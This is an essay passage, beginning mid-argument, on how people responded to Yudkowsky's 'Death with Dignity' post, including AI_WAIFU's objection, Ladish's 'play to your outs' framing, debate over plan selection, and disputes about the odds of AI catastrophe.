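Both measures need honest estimates, but bits are more sensitive to errors in very small estimates. A change from one in a billion to one in a million is a gain of ten bits, the same as a change from 0.1% to 51%. Someone who wants to feel useful could therefore be credited with ten bits just because their starting estimate was too low.

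### Other attitudes to long odds

Much of the argument over the post was about its emotional effect. The commenter AI_WAIFU rejected the framing whatever the odds, saying that helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up and that nobody would fight as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. AI_WAIFU also did not want to survive and then look back on having had such a goal.

Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI liked both the comment and the post. He thought the post helps people avoid losing touch with reality, the comment helps them avoid losing motivation, and people should use whichever attitude works for them. This seems sensible, but each attitude has a weakness to watch for. People who keep going by imagining victory should check their estimates more often, and people who have accepted failure should check whether they are still trying hard enough.

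Ladish proposed a different name, "playing to one's outs", for what he considered the same strategy. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's outs are the events that could still let them win. Suppose only one card in a remaining deck of 40 can save a player, and only if they keep a particular creature alive. A player trying to lose slowly might sacrifice that creature to survive another turn. Playing to one's outs means protecting it, even though the chance of drawing the card next is only 2.5%.

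*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* argues that this player knows the odds and keeps trying to win until the game is over. Ladish found "dying with dignity" depressing because it reminded him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. This is one secondhand report, but it suggests that a framing meant to keep people working can discourage them.

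Commenters objected that a Magic player can list their outs, but people who work on AI risk cannot. A person who thinks they have found the only way to win may sacrifice everything else for it, including opportunities they have not noticed. A player's outs might even include the next few turns going better than expected, in which case ordinary good moves are better than a gamble on a single card.

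Ladish accepted that he knew of no outs. He replied that a person without one should look for one, or work on something that any successful plan would probably need. He distinguished this from making a comforting assumption. If a plan has five necessary parts, someone can work on one without assuming that the other four will succeed. If the parts are independent, raising that part's chance of success from 25% to 50% doubles the plan's chance, even if the plan remains unlikely to work.

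Another objection was that damaging plans are much easier to find than good ones, so a slogan could inspire a hundred careful people and still do harm if it persuaded a few to try something drastic. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That example is not very reassuring, because the cult killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

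A defender of Yudkowsky's wording argued that people are better at judging which of two plans is more dignified than which is more likely to prevent disaster. Even when every plan seems to have a 0% chance, the defender argued, people can tell that one deserves three units of dignity and another four. If this is true, "dignity" helps people compare plans in a way that "outs" cannot. Nobody in the exchange tested the claim, however. People's sense of dignity may also favour plans that look noble over ones that help. For example, they might rate a brave public warning that everyone ignores above two years of checking someone else's code.

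*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* offers another reason to adopt dignity as a goal. It describes three options for people who can't bring themselves to act because success is so unlikely. They can change their psychology so that small chances motivate them, which would be best but is very hard, persuade themselves that success is likely, or replace the goal of survival with the goal of dignity. According to the post, Yudkowsky thinks changing the goal does less damage than changing the belief. Beliefs support one another, so people who convince themselves that their plan will work will also misjudge related questions, such as how fast AI is advancing and whom to trust.

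This is plausible, but a changed goal can also affect other decisions. A researcher who wants dignity may choose visible projects, stop after a respectable effort, or prefer colleagues who admire the same kind of failure. In a 2008 post called "Trying to Try", Yudkowsky argued that a person who sets out only to try will settle for a plan that counts as an attempt and stop looking for one that would succeed. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* likens the pursuit of dignity to trying to try, and defends it only as the lesser distortion.

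Defining dignity as log odds is meant to prevent this. An effort that looks respectable but leaves the odds unchanged earns no dignity. But the definition works only if people keep applying it, and Yudkowsky chose the word "dignity" partly so that they would not have to calculate. The novelist who says she wants to fail with dignity can test herself by asking whether she would do the same work if her only aim were to get the book published.

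Other critics disputed the odds. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* objects to the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon, and calls it very damaging if many people in the field adopt it. The view could do the most damage if the critics are right about the odds. Yudkowsky wrote that he was now trying a little less hard, having already earned plenty of dignity. Work that doubles the odds of survival adds about a tenth of a percentage point if the chance is 0.1%, but about 167 times as much if the chance is 50%.
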